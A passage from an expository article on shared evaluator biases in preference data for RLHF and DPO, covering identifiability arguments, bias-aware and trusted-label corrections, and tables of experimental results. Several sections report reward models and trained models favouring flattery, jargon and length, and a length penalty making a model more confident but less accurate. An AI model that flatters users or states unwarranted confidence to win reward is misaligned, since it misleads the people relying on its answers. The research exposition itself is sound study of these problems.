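Other evaluators could have no bias but a true reward of $r' = r + b$. On this pair and every other, they would give each label with the same probability as the biased evaluators. Both groups would therefore produce any given dataset with the same probability, so a method that uses only the labels can't treat them differently, whatever loss it minimizes and whichever labels it drops. If A is truly better for the biased group and B is truly better for the unbiased group, a method that picks A 70% of the time for the first group also picks A 70% of the time for the second, where A is the wrong choice.

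Looking at other pairs or asking the same person twice doesn't help correct a bias that evaluators share, although either can help distinguish a wrong label from a close call. Across all pairs, the biased labels match those that unbiased evaluators would give if the reward were different, and biased evaluators repeat their answers when asked again.

In the earlier example, the shorter answer is better by a true margin of 1, but every evaluator adds 1.5 to the longer one. Evaluators therefore act on a margin of −0.5, and the correct label appears only 38% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias. A majority vote of 25 evaluators picks the wrong answer about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the estimated margin is about −0.5 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data would seem to rule out the true value of +1.

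Armstrong and Mindermann made a more general version of this argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They considered an observer who tries to infer what people want from their behavior without knowing how rational they are. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. In the length example, the wrong explanation, that evaluators want long answers and judge them correctly, is simpler than the true one. To reject it, someone has to assume that length is not what makes an answer good, and observing more choices can't establish that.

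### What each method does with the correct 38%

The table shows the margin that each method fits to the shorter answer in this example, given a very large number of votes. The true margin is +1.

| Method | Fitted margin |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −0.50 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | −0.40 |
| Mixture likelihood or rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | −0.63 |
| Trimming the 10% of votes that fit worst | −0.81 |
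| R3M, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.83 |
| Sigmoid loss | falls without limit |
| Dropping every label that contradicts the model | falls without limit |

A flip rate below 1/2 changes how far a preference is from 50–50 but not which answer is preferred. The mixture likelihood and rDPO treat the evaluators' preference for the longer answer as weakened by flips, so they strengthen it. cDPO comes closest to the truth, but only because it shrinks every margin, including correct ones.

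Every vote that trimming removes in this example is right. Outside judges who share the bias would discard the same 38%.

Methods that estimate annotators' reliability can make the error worse. Suppose nine of ten annotators add the bonus for length and the tenth doesn't. On pairs like this one, each of the nine picks the longer answer 62% of the time, and the tenth picks it 27% of the time. If the developer scores annotators against the answer that most of them prefer, the nine appear to be 62% accurate and the tenth 27%. The Dawid–Skene voting weight is then 0.5 for each of the nine and −1 for the tenth, so the method reverses the only unbiased annotator's votes and gives them twice the weight of anyone else's.

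### Do real evaluators share biases?

People favor some features consistently. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that when one answer in a MultiPref pair has at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer answer wins about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points, win about as often against answers without it. These figures don't measure bias, though, because a longer or better organized answer may deserve to win.

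A controlled test changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result into a plain version, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of three commercial language models and four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular public preference dataset.

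The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39% of these pairs, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The commercial models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more than that ratio because it shows that people slightly disfavored the exaggerated versions while the models favored them.

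To find out where the models learned these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer used list formatting, it was labeled the winner 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labeled the winner 54.4% of the time, so the reward models seem to have learned a strong preference for jargon from a weak pattern in the data. The preference for lists is harder to call a bias, since people also tended to prefer the structured version in the controlled test.

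The evidence on whether people prefer answers that agree with the user is mixed too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's views are more likely to win in existing human preference data. The controlled test may have produced an even split because the judges were reading flattery aimed at somebody else. A user who holds the opinion might enjoy it more.

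### Strain as a possible common cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could give many annotators the same bias. Annotators who spend months reading about abuse or suicide, for low pay and with little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Many of them work for the same few contractors, so the effect could be similar across a large workforce.

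In the paper's hypothetical example, annotators make 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. This shifts an even split to 53–47 and adds 0.12 to the fitted margin. RLHF then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which more than triples them when $\beta = 0.1$.

These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes how people compare chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that annotators choose validating answers more often as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual annotators can test this prediction.

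If the hypothesis is right, this bias would be easier to detect than a constant one. The quality of an answer doesn't depend on how long the annotator has been working, so a preference for comforting answers that grows during a shift would show that something other than quality affects the labels. It would not show which labels to trust, because fresh annotators could be unbiased, or they could give comfort too little weight at first and improve with practice.

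### Naming the bias

The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing except the labels. A developer who is willing to declare that some feature shouldn't count has more to work with. BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, gives each annotator $k$ a bonus $\theta_k$ for answers with the declared feature, and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \theta_k\,\Delta\big),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the labeled winner has the feature, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 if both or neither do. With a bonus of 1.5 and a fitted margin of 0, a win by an answer with the feature has a gradient weight of 0.18, and a win against the feature has a weight of 0.82. The bias already explains much of the former, so the model learns less from it.

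Even when the feature is declared and every annotator is identified, the labels don't determine the size of the shared bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding any constant $c$ to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bonus, leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. Suppose length has no true value and three annotators have bonuses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their labels would have the same probabilities if length were truly worth 1 and their bonuses were −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The differences between annotators' bonuses can be estimated from the labels, as long as shared comparisons connect the annotators, but the average bonus cannot.

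BA-DPO therefore needs another source for the average. Training starts with every bonus at 0 and the model identical to the reference model. In the experiments, the bonuses took up most of the shared preference, so the model stayed fairly close to the reference model's rate of using the feature. A developer can also choose a target rate, such as one half. Either way, someone decides how common the feature should be, and the paper says explicitly that this is a normative choice.

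To test the method with a known bias, the researchers signed UltraFeedback answers with first names associated with a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who gave an average bonus of about 1 for women's names and for names associated with Black people. The table shows how often each trained model used such names.

| Names and model size | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO, one shared bonus | BA-DPO, individual bonuses |
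|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's, 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| Black, 0.5 billion | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Women's, 8 billion | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| Black, 8 billion | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift. Knowing who gave each label made almost no difference to the trained model, because the model is not given the annotator's identity and can learn only what the annotators have in common. The identities did make it possible to estimate each annotator's bias, and the estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values. The test favored BA-DPO because the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula it assumes. A method that gives more weight to groups the model serves badly removed only 4 to 18% of the shift, because it corrects differences between groups and these groups mostly shared the bias.

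On MultiPref, with real annotators and length as the declared feature, DPO raised the smaller model's average answer length from 289 tokens to 385. BA-DPO raised it to between 335 and 341, about half as large an increase. R-DPO, an older length correction, raised it only to 311.

Ferrara and colleagues compare how accurately each model predicts held-out labels on pairs that differ in length and on pairs that don't. DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differ, BA-DPO was 0 to 2 points more accurate, and R-DPO was 4 points less accurate. They conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias. But a model that had learned the true reward should also do worse on pairs that differ, because the evaluators' length bias affects those labels. If every true margin were 1 and the evaluators' shared bonus for length were also 1, a perfect model would correctly predict 73% of labels on pairs of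 equal length and 69% on the others, which is the same gap as R-DPO's. The comparison shows that BA-DPO and R-DPO both reduced the influence of length, but not which one came closer to the true reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use training data to specify which bias to correct. They take a response labeled as worse, have GPT-4o exaggerate one unwanted feature in it, and add a training pair in which the original preferred response beats this altered one. Fine-tuning reward models on such pairs reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so the added pairs made them favor both too little.

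### Correcting a biased teacher with trusted labels

Sometimes a developer can't name the bias but can get a few better labels. This is common when a language model labels most of the data cheaply and people label the rest. In the length example, 100 trusted votes on similar pairs would favor the shorter answer about 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The teacher chooses the shorter answer only 38% of the time, so 100 votes are easily enough to show that something is wrong with the teacher.

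Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use trusted labels to correct the loss for image generators. Their method, DeDPO, computes the loss on the teacher's labels over all pairs. It then adds a correction from the pairs that people have also labeled:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{average}}\big[\ell(\text{teacher})\big] + \underset{\text{trusted pairs}}{\text{average}}\big[\ell(\text{human}) - \ell(\text{teacher})\big].$$

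If the trusted pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the two teacher terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on human labels, however biased the teacher is. Like rDPO, the method is correct only on average, and it has a similar weakness. If people have labeled a quarter of the pairs, the formula multiplies each correction by four. When the teacher rejects A and a person prefers it, the target probability for A becomes 4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so training can keep increasing the margin without reaching the target. Pham and colleagues put equal numbers of trusted and other pairs in each batch, which reduces the factor to two, but the target is then 2, which is still impossible. Their training runs were short, with 1,000 steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger.

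The experiment used 1,250 human-labeled pairs and 3,750 pairs labeled by Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen agreed with people on 83% of pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
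| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The smaller model, SD1.5, did slightly worse when Qwen's labels were added without a correction than when they were left out. With the correction, both models did about as well as with four times as many human labels. In a separate comparison, label smoothing and a distributionally robust loss both scored below DeDPO, as expected, because they were designed for other kinds of error. The gains were much smaller on a second dataset, where Qwen agreed with people 93% of the time. Human raters preferred DeDPO's images overall to those from the uncorrected mixture, but only by 54% to 46%.

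The teacher must not have learned from the trusted labels. If it has, it will tend to agree with them, and the correction will shrink towards zero even if the teacher is still biased on other pairs.

### Accepting some bias to reduce scatter

A small trusted set makes the correction noisy. *ABC-Align* therefore keeps part of the teacher's bias when removing it would add too much scatter. It gives the trusted gradient a weight of

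$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient and $n$ is the number of trusted labels in the batch. $S$ measures the scatter in the human gradients that the teacher's gradients can't predict. The bias that remains is $(1-a)B$. With $S = 1$ and $n = 50$, a teacher bias of 0.5 gives $a = 0.93$ and leaves a bias of 0.04. A teacher bias of 0.1 gives $a = 0.33$ and leaves 0.07. So the method removes most of a large bias and tolerates most of a small one. In practice it estimates the weights during training.

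The paper's larger experiments mostly use random flips, but one tests reward models as teachers, and these teachers' errors were concentrated on particular styles of answer. People labeled 5% of the pairs. The table shows how accurately the trained reward model ranked held-out pairs. PP-SSL is an earlier correction that, like DeDPO, allows no bias.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mixture | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
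|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher, but part of its lead probably has another cause. The teacher in the last row is a reward model with a random output layer. Its labels agree with people no more often than random guesses would, yet adding them to the human labels appears to raise accuracy by 5 points. ABC-Align also did better with the 74% teacher than with the 82% teacher. Chance or differences in training may explain some of these gaps.

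### Weighting the data to suit a trusted set

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use trusted pairs only to decide how much each ordinary pair should count. They train a reward model on weighted pairs and measure its loss on the trusted pairs. They differentiate through the training process to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that loss, then adjust the weights and repeat.

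Weights can't be negative, so the method never reverses a label. It can still correct the length bias, because some evaluators choose the shorter answer. If wins by the shorter answer count $e^{1.5}$ (about 4.5) times as much as wins by the longer one, the shorter answer's share rises from 38% to 73%. If every evaluator always chose the longer answer, there would be no correct labels to give more weight.

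The paper's theorem on biased labels similarly relies on a few trusted examples. It covers a linear model whose training labels are right for half the possible inputs and wrong by a fixed amount for the rest. With enough training data, training on the subset that gives the lowest loss on the trusted examples reduces the error to zero, but training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the trusted examples does not. The theorem assumes that the developer can find the best subset, while the actual method only improves the weights step by step.

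Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. The trusted set was 6,796 comparisons on science, math and coding, labeled by qualified people or by programs that checked the answers. Weighting reduced the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing would give a loss of 0.693. Some of this gain comes from selecting relevant topics rather than correcting labels. In a test that more closely resembled learning from a biased teacher, they combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash. The unweighted mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but adding weights made it better than either source.

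All three methods pass on whatever bias the trusted evaluators have. If these evaluators overrate the longer answer by 1.2 instead of 1.5, a perfect correction still leaves the shorter answer behind by 0.2. Pham and colleagues note, for example, that human raters favor photorealistic images even when those images follow the prompt less closely. DeDPO adjusts the teacher's labels to match these raters, so it reproduces that preference.

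### Removing one bias can bring out another

A successful correction can still leave the trained model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against a strong reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs per setting.

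| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

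A length penalty could make a model's answers more confident. Suppose longer answers tend to include more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6. The reward model gives 1.5 for each standard deviation of length and 0.8 for each standard deviation of confidence. If both features are normally distributed and $\beta = 1$, the two preferences almost cancel, and training shifts average confidence by $0.8 - 0.6 \times 1.5 = -0.1$ standard deviations. If a penalty removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by 0.8 standard deviations.

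Lamparth and colleagues interpret their result as this kind of shift. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and the drop in trivia accuracy may instead have come from shorter answers, which leave less room to work out a fact. A run that penalized length and confidence together would help separate the two explanations.

The same could happen with flattery. In a sample of 14,375 answers by eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favor agreement, although the penalty in the training experiment didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

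Other studies have found similar side effects. In the MultiPref experiments, R-DPO at its published strength cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown from 62% under DPO to 70%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to school math questions. An older model favored correct answers more when they were wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for wordiness, were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

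Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss these failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, with the same correction and the same test results, can lead to a better model, a new bias or a worse model, depending on the reference model that training starts from. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every answer, because training can move the model towards answers that are rare in the test set. One published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together, but within individual prompts, four of the five reward models then favored shorter answers.

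A survey of 30 published corrections found that none was published with enough information to rule out a new bias. It recommends using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, starting from at least two different reference models, and measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their accuracy. This test would rule out a new bias only in the features it measures.
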